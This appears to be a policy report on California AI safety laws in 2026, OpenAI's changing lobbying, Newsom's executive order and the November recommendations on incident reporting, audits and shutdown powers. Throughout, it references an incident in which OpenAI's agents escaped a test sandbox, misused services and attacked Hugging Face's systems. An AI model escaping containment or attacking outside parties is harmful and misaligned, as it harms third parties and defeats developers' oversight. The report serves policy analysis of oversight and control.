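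Reports differ on when Newsom signed them, but the date was almost certainly Wednesday 9 September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), published the next afternoon, gives that day. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), a press release of 18 September, is consistent with that date because it places the signing "last week".

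One law, SB 813, sets up a process for the state to designate "independent verification organizations" with the technical expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to address them. The other, AB 1405, covers auditors who check whether a company has the internal controls, processes or systems it needs to comply with state law. The California Government Operations Agency must create a registry of these auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out these audits. AB 1405 also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

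Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) points out that neither law makes a company hire anyone. If OpenAI wanted an outside firm to check whether it was following its SB 53 safety framework, AB 1405 would probably apply, and from 2029 the firm would have to be on the registry. But OpenAI could decide not to have the audit. Neither law would have required anyone to inspect the sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped from in July, or to tell Cal OES about the escape.

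There is still a reasonable case for starting with the assessors. Requiring companies to be audited, with no standard for who can do the auditing, could produce many worthless audits, so the state would first need a way to tell good auditors from bad ones. Illinois has already passed an audit requirement, but the audits do not begin until 2028.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills. According to Xinhua, it argued that California would be building its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing, which could add to fragmentation. OpenAI had made much the same argument against separate state rules in 2025, but it supported these bills.

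### Chatbots and gene synthesis

OpenAI also supported two bills that have little to do with frontier safety audits or incident reports. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to adopt protections for children, including age checks, parental controls and crisis support. It also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output. Newsom signed it on 10 September.

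OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, worked on SB 1119 with its authors. Forlini (2026) reported in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that the talks sometimes became heated, though her sources did not disclose the most contentious points. In a letter to Newsom on 28 August, OpenAI (2026) "strongly" supported the bill and listed independent audits among the provisions it backed. Of the four bills, only SB 1119 requires AI companies to undergo outside audits, and those audits concern children's safety, not catastrophic risk.

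Under AB 1864, companies that make genetic material to order must verify who their customers are and check what they are sending out, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September. The law addresses one danger from AI, that a model could help someone design a biological weapon, by making the physical ingredients harder to obtain. It places no requirements on the companies that develop the models.

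### OpenAI's September post

Lehane announced OpenAI's support for all four bills on 9 September, in the post that set out its proposal for notifying the victims of a break-in. The legislature had already passed all four, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day. The endorsement could hardly have affected those two, but it put OpenAI on record in favor of laws that some of the software industry opposed.

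Lehane admitted that "some of these bills we did not endorse in the past". He said OpenAI had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He didn't identify the bills or explain OpenAI's earlier doubts about them.

SB 813 is the most likely candidate. Lehane wrote that OpenAI still preferred the federal government to require technical assessments, as it had proposed in June, but that California could help establish the rules "in the absence of federal action". That preference would explain why OpenAI had held back from a state bill on the subject. SB 1119 might be another candidate, given the difficult negotiations, although OpenAI had endorsed it twelve days before the post. There is no similar clue for AB 1405 or AB 1864. OpenAI could have withheld its endorsement from a bill without opposing it, and Lehane did not say that the company had argued against any of the four.

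The post also said that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, without saying since when. That is accurate for the period after Newsom signed the law but misleading about August 2025, when Lehane asked Newsom to let companies like OpenAI satisfy the state's rules by signing up to another body's rules.

Lehane also called on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned, based on what a model can do. He proposed common requirements for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules on incident reporting, and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors on their own. OpenAI said it would also work with other leading labs on voluntary standards and seek compatible rules abroad.

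OpenAI had already proposed a national law in its June blueprint, but Lehane's advice to the states had changed more. In July, he had warned them against "policy creep" beyond a short list of essentials. Now he wrote that states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar" until Congress acted, and that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place". He still favored reverse federalism, but he accepted that the states' common standard could get stricter before Congress adopted it.

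He also disclosed that OpenAI supported independent audits in a frontier safety bill pending in Massachusetts. That support and its endorsement of the Illinois law make it harder to explain why OpenAI had not asked California for audits in August. If it thought audits belonged only in federal law, it would not have supported them in two other states.

OpenAI's support had limits. Lehane wanted frontier rules to apply only to the "handful" of well-resourced labs developing the most capable systems, not to startups or researchers far from the frontier. He also warned against using safety rules to restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download. He did not mention preemption, but he pointed to the June blueprint as the path to a federal law, and that blueprint would have Congress override state laws on the same risks.

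### Newsom's order of 18 September

Nine days after signing the two assessor laws, Newsom told the state to implement them faster and to study much stronger rules. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application process for verification organizations. It also set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the agency's work on the auditor registry, thirteen months earlier than AB 1405 requires. The order does not bind auditors, so the ban on unregistered audits presumably still starts in 2029.

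The order did not change SB 53, which only the legislature can do. It asked the agency, working with Cal OES and national experts, to advise on how feasible and effective these changes to state law would be:

- requiring large frontier developers to host a verification organization inside their labs, where it would carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies produce;
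- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

Under the order, the wider definition should cover incidents that large frontier developers had recently reported. Governor Newsom's press release gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. Newsom was clearly acknowledging that the existing definition had a gap, although he did not say that he or the legislature had been wrong to adopt it.

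The press release was less accurate about the outside checks. It said the state was considering having independent third parties *write* companies' safety plans, but the order asks only about having them *verify* the plans. Verification would show whether a plan met an outside standard, but if a third party wrote the plan, the company would no longer decide what to promise.

Some of these ideas, including outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, had been in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Kuang (2026) called this a "change of tune" in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. But the order did not require companies to build a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Around this time, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would commit to third-party monitoring, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Under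 a voluntary commitment like this, a company can choose its monitor and end the arrangement.

### The November recommendations

Newsom released the resulting report on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), its main proposals were that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The report also recommended giving the state power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement.

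These ideas go well beyond what OpenAI requested in August. They would replace much of SB 53's approach of holding companies to their own plans. The table compares the existing law and the recommendations with the positions Lehane set out in September.

| Subject | SB 53 as it stands | November recommendation | OpenAI's September position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, under a narrow definition | Within 48 hours for critical incidents, with more incidents covered | Written notice to victims; federal reporting of other serious incidents |
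| Outside checks | None required | Mandatory testing and verification | Prefers federal assessments; supports audits in Illinois and Massachusetts |
| Safety standards | Each company writes its own framework | The state sets a baseline | Congress sets national requirements |
| Stopping a dangerous model | No state power to order it | State can order an emergency shutdown | Governments should agree standards for when development slows or stops |
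| Recursive self-improvement | No specific rule | State can cap it | Not until it is safe |
| Companies covered | Developers above a computing threshold, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Baseline standards for all AI companies | Only a handful of leading labs |

The change to incident reporting could matter most for an event like July's. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after it ended, so a report due within 48 hours of that day would have come too late to warn anyone. But staff had found agents misusing a service inside the sandbox on 27 June. If the wider definition had covered that discovery, a report would have been due on 29 June, twelve days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. A definition limited to attacks on other companies would not have required that report.

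A shutdown power also depends on reporting, since state officials can't order a company to stop a model they know nothing about. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the power as a backstop for when a company refuses to contain a system itself. In July, OpenAI did not recognize how serious the problem was, but it did not refuse to act. A state official who had received a clear report in June might have pressed the company to stop the tests.

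The report's advisers also considered who pays the auditors, and suggested that the state license verification organizations and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence. They wanted California to consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. His own employer faces this pressure, since METR was one of the organizations behind the outside investigation at OpenAI in August.

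Another recommendation would protect contractors and former employees who report safety problems. Lawmakers had covered contractors in the July 2025 version of SB 53 but dropped them that September.

Safety advocates welcomed the report. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had criticized a federal bill for overriding too many state laws, called the report "excellent", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Anthropic was more cautious, saying only that it was encouraged to see the report advance discussion of issues such as independent evaluation.

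### Where OpenAI and California still differed

OpenAI's September position was compatible with the report on several broad aims, including mandatory rules, independent verification and limits on dangerous development. The biggest difference was over who should be in charge of frontier safety. OpenAI wanted Congress to take over eventually, while Newsom urged Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", which would leave California free to go further. If Congress followed OpenAI's June blueprint, a stronger SB 53 could last only until the federal law took effect.

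They could also clash over recursive self-improvement. Lehane wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that OpenAI should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". Newsom's office similarly defined recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor without human input. But Lost Coast Outpost described the recommendation as allowing limits on "the use of AI to design AI", which is much broader. Limits that broad could affect OpenAI's plan to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision. Whether OpenAI could support such a law would depend on which definition the legislature chose.

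The scope of the baseline standards is another likely dispute. OpenAI has argued since 2025 that small developers should not carry the same burden as large ones. Newsom's office said the standards should apply to all AI companies, though a bill could set lighter duties for smaller ones.

### Plans for 2027

Newsom had less than six weeks left in his term to turn the recommendations into law. In September he had suggested a special legislative session, and in late November he said he was "ready to go". But he wanted legislative leaders to agree before he called lawmakers back, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026).

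At the start of December, Newsom chose a more limited step. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that he planned an executive order to help state agencies implement new AI safety laws quickly once the legislature passed them. Such an order could save months of preparation, but it could not require OpenAI to report another incident like July's.

Lawmakers could propose new bills from 7 December. Becerra said he would work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". He also said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", which suggests he would support mandatory outside checks. He did not commit to the report's 48-hour deadline or to a particular definition of a reportable incident.

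## How did reporters, lawmakers and safety advocates describe the change?

Reporters mostly described the August request as an about-face. OpenAI did reverse its position on whether California should impose its own safety rules on the company, but some coverage overstated its earlier opposition to SB 53 and made the change look more sudden than it was. Newsom's office and Wiener's spokesperson did not respond when Politico asked about the request. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the law's sponsors, welcomed the proposal but not the way OpenAI presented it.

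### The press coverage

Engadget called the request "a surprising 180". The Next Web similarly described SB 53 in its headline as a law OpenAI "once fought", but also presented the request as a response to the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local did too, writing that OpenAI's leaders had called for a stronger law "in light of the summer attack".

Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing in Fortune, focused more on what OpenAI might gain. He suggested that the request could help the company show regulators and investors that it cared about safety, and quoted an executive who thought new rules might hold back smaller competitors. He also wrote that OpenAI had broken with the assumption that all companies want less regulation. Anthropic had already done so when it endorsed SB 53 a year earlier.

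According to The Next Web, Business Insider's Pranav Dixit was more cynical, pointing out that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. This criticism applies better to OpenAI's decision to delay its own work than to its request for a stronger law, because the company could end a voluntary pause whenever it liked but couldn't opt out of a law.

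These descriptions are compatible, because a company can change its mind after an accident and still expect to benefit from the new rules. The factual errors in the coverage are a bigger problem. Some also appeared in stories about OpenAI's wider state strategy, including one Gizmodo published before the incident and one Forlini wrote for Fortune in September.

| Statement | Where it appeared | What the record shows |
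|---|---|---|
| OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024 | Engadget | Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. The bill OpenAI opposed in 2024 was SB 1047. |
| SB 53 took effect in 2025 | Engadget | Newsom signed it in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. |
| OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 | Quiroz-Gutierrez | OpenAI's letter asked for a way around rules like SB 53's. It did not ask Newsom or lawmakers to reject the bill. |
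| Companies must report a loss of control that causes "injuries or damages" | Quiroz-Gutierrez | The signed law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. |
| OpenAI "ultimately endorsed" SB 53 | Gizmodo | OpenAI welcomed the law after Newsom had signed it. |
| Lehane is vice president of global policy | Forlini | He is chief global affairs officer. Ann O'Leary is vice president of global policy. |

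Engadget's mistake about 2024 exaggerates the change. SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024 and vetoed that September (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). OpenAI wrote "OPPOSE" at the top of its letter about that bill and never wrote anything so direct about SB 53. A reader who confuses the two bills would think OpenAI had tried to block the same law it later asked to strengthen.

The Next Web's article is more accurate than its headline. Under the heading "OpenAI fought the first version", it describes the company's opposition to SB 1047, then reports that OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, which is very different from fighting the bill.

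The same article reports that OpenAI wanted the law "to reach models still in training". SB 53 already covered unreleased models but did not require developers to monitor them, a requirement OpenAI wanted to add.

Quiroz-Gutierrez's description of the reporting rule could mislead readers about why people thought the law needed changing. If the rule covered any loss of control that caused damage, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack, because Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

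His statement that OpenAI "lobbied against" SB 53 is harder to judge. Project Liberty wrote in October 2025 that most industry executives had stayed neutral on the bill and not publicly opposed it. But public neutrality may not mean much, because Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the bill's critics were making their case mostly in Wiener's office, not in newspaper columns. Calvin told Politico in May 2026 that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken both SB 53 and SB 1047.

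Calvin followed the negotiations closely, but he was on the opposite side from OpenAI, and he did not say which parts of SB 53 the company had tried to weaken. If he is right, OpenAI lobbied against *parts* of the bill, and Quiroz-Gutierrez's wording would be imprecise but not baseless.

### How far was it a reversal?

The best case for calling the change a reversal is that OpenAI did change its position on whether California should bind it with state rules. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, Wiener replied that the bill only asked large AI labs to do "what they've already committed to doing", according to PYMNTS. OpenAI was resisting a state law that would have made some of its voluntary promises binding. In August 2025, it asked California to accept a federal agreement or a signature on the EU's code in place of the state's own requirements. A year later, it asked California to require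 monitoring and security measures much like those it had adopted itself.

OpenAI still wanted the federal government to regulate frontier AI in the long run. Lehane told the Guardian that he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development, The Next Web reported. He thought the opportunity to pass one would come in early 2027, with a new Congress. OpenAI had also wanted federal rules in 2024 and 2025, but the pause mechanism goes well beyond what it was asking for then.

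Forlini called the new strategy "an abrupt departure" from OpenAI's focus a year earlier on stopping state AI laws. Her main evidence is a 2025 LinkedIn post in which Lehane discussed proposals for a federal moratorium on such laws. He wrote that OpenAI supported "the goal of a strong, national approach" and would "take direction from Congress" on how to get there. Forlini thought this strongly suggested that OpenAI favored the moratorium. Her reading is reasonable, especially since Bloomberg Law named OpenAI as a leader of the lobbying for preemption, but the passage she quoted does not endorse the moratorium.

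Engadget's word "abrupt" is also doubtful. Politico had described OpenAI's strategy in May, three months before the August request, and summed it up as "If you can't beat the state AI 'patchwork,' co-opt it." By then OpenAI had already endorsed the Illinois bill, which included mandatory audits.

Politico also reported that California and New York had passed rules that "largely reflect the company's preferred policies" after substantial input from OpenAI's lobbyists, which complicates the idea that OpenAI fought SB 53. But Lehane wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, before lawmakers made their deepest cuts to the bill between late August and early September, so OpenAI could have resisted the stronger bill and been fairly content with the weaker law.

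If so, a complete reversal would have meant asking California to put back what lawmakers had removed. OpenAI's August request would not have restored the yearly independent audits, the $10 million maximum penalty or the wider rules on which incidents to report to the state. The company instead asked for new duties and left most of the 2025 compromise unchanged.

Headlines did not mention that one part of the change was sudden. On 15 July 2026, Lehane had warned states against "policy creep" beyond a short list of common elements, which did not include mandatory monitoring during training. Five weeks later, after the Hugging Face attack had become public, OpenAI asked California to require such monitoring. OpenAI therefore supported state safety laws before the incident, but was willing to ask one state to go beyond the common elements only afterwards.

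### What lawmakers said about the request

Newsom's office and Wiener's spokesperson did not answer Politico's questions, according to The Next Web. The articles by The Next Web, Engadget and Quiroz-Gutierrez do not quote any state lawmaker on OpenAI's proposal.

Mission Local's September article mentions OpenAI's request, but its quotes from Wiener, Bauer-Kahan, Newsom's spokesperson and Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, are about other subjects. Wiener argued that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Bores criticized Newsom for vetoing that bill and argued that governments should plan for an attack before it happens. Newsom's spokesperson defended the governor's record. Bauer-Kahan's comments come from the hearing on 10 August, eleven days before OpenAI's post. The article does not quote Jerry McNerney, the senator behind one of the two laws on outside assessors. His statement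 at the end of August was about his own bill.

OpenAI published the proposal so late in the session that even a lawmaker who liked it might have seen little point in taking it up before 2027, so the silence doesn't show that any lawmaker disliked it.

On 3 September, Wiener and Bores went further than OpenAI's August request by joining other lawmakers in calling for frontier companies to slow down AI development. Wiener did not support a complete pause, and told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can already download and modify countless open models. He was running for Congress with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, though not from the companies themselves. Nothing connects that support to his silence on OpenAI's request.

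Wiener had said more about federal legislation before OpenAI had a detailed federal plan. When Republican leaders were promising to override state AI laws through Congress, he predicted that any federal law doing so "will be litigated", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. He argued that Congress's power to preempt state law is typically tied to passing its own comprehensive rules.

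This argument is much stronger against a bare moratorium than against OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, which would replace the state laws with federal requirements. Wiener won his election, and *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (Pho, 2026) described him joining a Democratic majority that appeared ready to regulate AI comprehensively. He may therefore have to decide whether to vote for federal requirements that override SB 53, while someone else in Sacramento works to strengthen the state law.

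Newsom's executive order of 18 September dealt with the same subject as OpenAI's request but did not endorse it. He asked for advice on widening the definition of a reportable incident, a change OpenAI had not requested from California.

### What safety advocates said

Calvin had more reason than most to distrust OpenAI, which had subpoenaed him while lawmakers were debating SB 53, but he called its August post a good clarification. According to The Next Web, he welcomed the specific request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers, and he thought it helped to have OpenAI say so.

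The request had little chance of becoming law that year, so it was probably most useful in giving lawmakers who want to regulate models in training and testing a leading developer to quote in support. OpenAI's June blueprint had proposed incident reporting only for deployed models, but by August the company was asking for rules on models at those earlier stages.

Calvin was less impressed by the rest of the post. He found OpenAI's line about supporting SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved while the legislature was considering the bill. He also complained about OpenAI's "obsession" with reverse federalism, which he said "seems kinda like normal federalism to me".

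He has a point about the name, because it isn't unusual for states to try out a policy that Congress later adopts. But ordinary federalism doesn't require states to pass matching laws, as OpenAI wants, or Congress to then override those laws, as its blueprint proposes. Advocates who want California to stay free to go further have more reason to worry about the override than about the name.

Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI and now leads a verification institute, criticized AI companies more generally in the Guardian. "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails," he wrote. He noted that several companies calling for rules in 2026 had, within the previous year, campaigned to get rid of most of the AI laws that states had passed.

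The dates support Brundage, since OpenAI made its request only eight months after President Trump's order against state AI laws, which followed months of lobbying by AI companies. Brundage's institute could gain from laws that require outside checks on AI companies, but that doesn't affect his point about consistency. His criticism would be weaker if the companies kept supporting strong rules after the attention faded.

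A Google DeepMind employee who spoke to Dixit was less interested in OpenAI's motives and saw the recent breakouts as a warning to harden the environments where companies train their models. The employee was one of 1,134 AI insiders who had asked Washington in July for a way to slow the race, and still thought government intervention was necessary after OpenAI's voluntary pause, because only the leading companies are in a position to slow down. "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" the employee asked, referring to Elon Musk's AI company. This reasoning supports binding rules like the ones OpenAI requested, though the employee was talking about the pause and not about SB 53.

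None of the outsiders quoted by The Next Web or Quiroz-Gutierrez welcomed the request without reservation. Calvin came closest.

### Opponents of a stronger law

The same articles quote no trade group or investor opposing the request. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded in September 2025 that several trade groups opposed SB 53 itself. Industry lobby groups still opposed the law after Newsom signed it, according to the United States Studies Centre.

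According to Transformer, critics said in 2025 that SB 53 would force companies to file needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a messy patchwork of state laws. The first two complaints don't apply well to OpenAI's proposal. Monitoring a model during a test is a safety practice rather than paperwork, and OpenAI did not ask for companies to send the results to the state or publish them. A notice to a hacked company might reveal something about the model involved, but much less than a public report would.

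The complaint about a patchwork of state laws applies better, because if California alone had adopted the monitoring duty, its law would have differed more from New York's and Illinois's, at least until they adopted the same duty. OpenAI had made this argument in July, so a trade group could have cited Lehane's warning about "policy creep" to oppose his company's request.

Another likely objection is the expense and delay of complying. Darren Kimura, the executive Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted, runs AI Squared, which makes systems for controlling AI. He expected the new duties to require more staff, technology and internal review, all of which "slow down development". But he did not oppose the duties, and said such protections might be necessary as models become more advanced.

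The technology industry also had money to spend on a fight over a stronger law. Politico reported in May that super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent a combined $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature. The article does not connect that spending to SB 53, and Meta and Google had not formally opposed the bill in 2025. Still, the spending means that lawmakers who take up OpenAI's proposal in 2027 can't assume the rest of the industry will accept it.

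## Why did OpenAI change its position?

The Hugging Face incident best explains why OpenAI asked California for new safeguards in August 2026, but it can't explain why the company had started backing stronger state laws in May. OpenAI's plan for a national standard better explains that earlier shift, and pressure from the public and its own staff may have contributed. The idea that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors has the least support, although the company may well have wanted them to bear the same costs.

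OpenAI has stated some of its motives. It has cited recent incidents, the growing capabilities of AI models, its wish for a national standard and the need for public confidence. It has not said that it wanted to raise rivals' costs, influence an investigation or reassure investors, so those motives are inferences. A stated motive isn't necessarily the main one, because companies prefer to give reasons that sound good. But each explanation leads to different expectations about the request:

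| Explanation | Timing | Content | Cost to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents and new capabilities | Soon after an incident or a jump in capabilities | Fixes for what went wrong | Possibly high |
| Competitive advantage | Once OpenAI can comply | Rules that OpenAI meets and rivals don't | Lower than for rivals |
| A national standard | When states are ready to legislate, with or without an incident | Rules that match other states' laws | Low enough to accept nationwide |
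| Reputation and legal exposure | Soon after bad publicity or a legal threat | Visible commitments that add little liability | Low |

### Incidents and new capabilities

In July, OpenAI's models attacked outsiders during a test, a danger that a lawmaker could reasonably have treated as hypothetical until then. OpenAI cited recent incidents when it asked for a stronger law in August.

Five days later, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and predicted that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon have similar capabilities. If so, better safeguards at OpenAI alone would not be enough, which is a good reason to want a law. 김 also wrote that the incident appeared to have prompted the company's change of position, but did not cite anyone at OpenAI.

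The timing of the August request fits this explanation well. In late July, OpenAI was still saying little about the attack. Its president, Greg Brockman, dodged reporters' questions, and a spokesperson promised a technical report after a review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI asked for a stronger law about four weeks later, when that review was nearly complete.

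The incident can't explain OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois audit bill, though, because the company backed it in mid-May, before its agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. Rising capabilities might explain some of the earlier change, since Politico reported in May that worries about catastrophic risks were growing as companies released models that could fuel destructive cyberattacks. In September, Lehane cited a jump in capabilities, but he was explaining his endorsement of other California bills, so his remark doesn't establish the reason for the earlier change.

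The attack only partly explains what OpenAI asked for. The company requested monitoring and stronger internal security, which would address two of the failures behind the attack, but it did not ask California to make companies act on warnings or report such attacks to the state.

OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported expert estimates that the computing used to investigate the attack cost another $4 million to $15 million. These sums are small for a company of OpenAI's size, and the delay to its largest planned reinforcement learning run may have mattered more. The spending is good evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but weaker evidence of why it asked for a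 law, because it had taken on these costs before asking.

### Competitive advantage

Darren Kimura, the AI Squared executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI already has the staff and systems to absorb the cost of monitoring, while "smaller upstarts" would have to pay for new teams, technology and review committees. OpenAI made the same argument against state rules in its 2025 letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura thought the duties could protect OpenAI's lead and still be necessary.

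The Next Web made a similar argument about the national rules Lehane proposed in September. It said well-resourced labs already did everything on his list, so large companies could easily meet a federal minimum, while a smaller one would have to build a new department to do so. This overstates how prepared OpenAI was, because the company had to stop some of its training for two weeks in August while it strengthened its research systems. Any lead it had in complying with these rules was only weeks old.

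OpenAI described its new safeguards on 18 August, and three days later it asked California to require similar ones. A company seeking an advantage would wait until it could comply before asking for such a rule, but a company that had only just worked out which safeguards it needed might do the same. The timing therefore doesn't help much in choosing between the two explanations.

Lehane addressed the competition argument in his September post. He said a federal law should limit frontier rules to a handful of well-resourced labs and avoid "entrenching incumbents". He argued that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than at the frontier. A company trying to shut out competitors would have more reason to ask for rules that also covered smaller developers.

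SB 53's thresholds mostly support Lehane. If lawmakers had limited the new duties to developers above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the cost would have fallen on rivals such as Google, Meta and Anthropic where their models passed the computing threshold. Google and Meta are much richer than OpenAI, so the cost of monitoring would hardly keep them out of the market.

Kimura's argument is stronger if the duties apply to companies below the revenue threshold. In August, OpenAI did not say which developers should monitor their models, so the duty might have applied to a startup with little revenue that trained a large enough model. SB 1047 paired the same computing threshold with a training cost of $100 million. If a startup spent that much and monitored all of it at OpenAI's rate, it would pay about $20 million more for computing. The extra computing would probably cost less, because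 OpenAI's system covers only its riskiest work, but the startup would also have to pay for the staff and committees Kimura described. These costs could matter to a few well-funded newcomers, but most startups don't train models anywhere near that size.

A more plausible competitive motive is that OpenAI wants its rivals to bear the same monitoring costs. If monitoring adds 20% to OpenAI's computing costs, a rival that doesn't monitor can do 20% more of the same work with the same computing budget. A law requiring every covered lab to monitor would remove that disadvantage. Senator Scott Wiener's office noted in 2025 that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all made voluntary safety commitments, and any of them could gain by abandoning its commitments while the others kept theirs. OpenAI could want to prevent this and also sincerely want safer models.

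Neither version accounts well for OpenAI's concern about Chinese competitors. Lehane had warned in 2025 that burdens on American companies would help them. A year later, he told the Guardian that open-source models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind the leading closed models, according to The Next Web. By that reasoning, the duties OpenAI requested would make it slightly harder for the company to stay ahead of some of the competitors it worried about most.

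### A national standard

Lehane explained this motive to Politico two months before OpenAI disclosed the incident, saying that having big states copy one another would "create the standards that we originally called for at the federal level". By this account, OpenAI still wanted largely the same standards but was now seeking them through the states. The state laws it favored were generally weaker than safety advocates wanted, and in Politico's view they would give OpenAI a stable legal framework with little new liability for catastrophic harm.

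OpenAI gave the same reason in the August request itself. It was also hiring for a long campaign. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported on 5 September that the company had recruited three people to work on state policy:

- Jessica Schumer, the daughter of Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, for the Northeast;
- Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican policy veteran who came from Meta, for the Southeast;
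- Thomas MacLellan, a cybersecurity policy specialist, for state cyber defense.

Axios described reverse federalism as a way around Congress's inability to pass technology laws. That fits the timing of OpenAI's earlier change. After Congress twice failed to block state AI laws in 2025, OpenAI had good reason to think that states would keep legislating and that it would do better to influence their laws than to wait for a federal law.

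The strategy explains the August request less well. If OpenAI had only wanted matching laws, it would have asked California to add audits like those in Illinois, not a monitoring duty that would have made California's law different.

OpenAI may have expected the other states to follow, as New York had followed SB 53. Before the attack, Lehane had warned states not to go beyond the essentials, but in September he accepted that the common rules could get stricter. Most likely, the attack changed OpenAI's view of what the common standard should contain, but not its plan for spreading it.

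Even if OpenAI accepted a tougher California law because it expected Congress to override it, the national rules Lehane supported would have replaced the California monitoring duty with a similar one. OpenAI's June blueprint called for federal preemption, but in September Lehane wrote that developers "should be required to monitor" for misaligned behavior. He also wanted federal reporting rules for serious incidents.

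OpenAI has also been selective about which state proposals it supports. The Next Web noted that the company said nothing in September about a proposal from Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions, including a power to suspend an AI company from operating in the state. OpenAI can't be expected to comment on every proposal, and its silence doesn't show that it opposed this one. Still, supporting some proposals and not others is consistent with wanting rules it finds acceptable rather than more regulation in general.

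### Reputation, lawsuits and investors

OpenAI has said openly that it wants the public's trust and why that trust matters commercially. In May, Lehane told Politico that a government role in AI safety "gives confidence to the public about the nature of this technology". He presented relatively strong state laws as a way to halt or reverse growing public opposition to AI. *Pacing our model development*, from OpenAI's policy newsletter, described trustworthy models as essential to better products and wider use of AI. In September, Lehane wrote that a technical lead would matter little if people and governments did not trust AI enough to adopt it.

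Some of the pressure came from inside the company. At a tense meeting in May, employees pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman and his wife were funding, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Employees had also said they were disappointed that OpenAI supported the Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. In the following weeks, OpenAI dropped its support for that bill and endorsed the one with mandatory audits. On 1 June, OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no outside political group spoke for it.

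Transformer doesn't claim that the employees caused the switch in Illinois, and OpenAI could have had other reasons. But the order of events makes staff pressure a serious possibility, and few other explanations could account for a change before the incident.

After the attack, the pressure on OpenAI became much more public. Within days, executives at other AI companies demanded details, and a call for mandatory disclosure and a legislative hearing followed. OpenAI's request came in a LinkedIn post ten days before the end of the legislative session, with no bill attached, as one would expect from a company that mainly wanted to be seen supporting regulation. It also left out higher penalties and new reports to the state, the two additions most likely to increase OpenAI's legal risk.

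That is the best evidence for a reputational motive, but it also has an innocent explanation. OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers only on 20 July, which left it about six weeks of the session to investigate and decide what to propose. It also made a more detailed proposal for notifying victims in September, after the session had ended. It would have had less reason to do so if it had wanted only good publicity in August.

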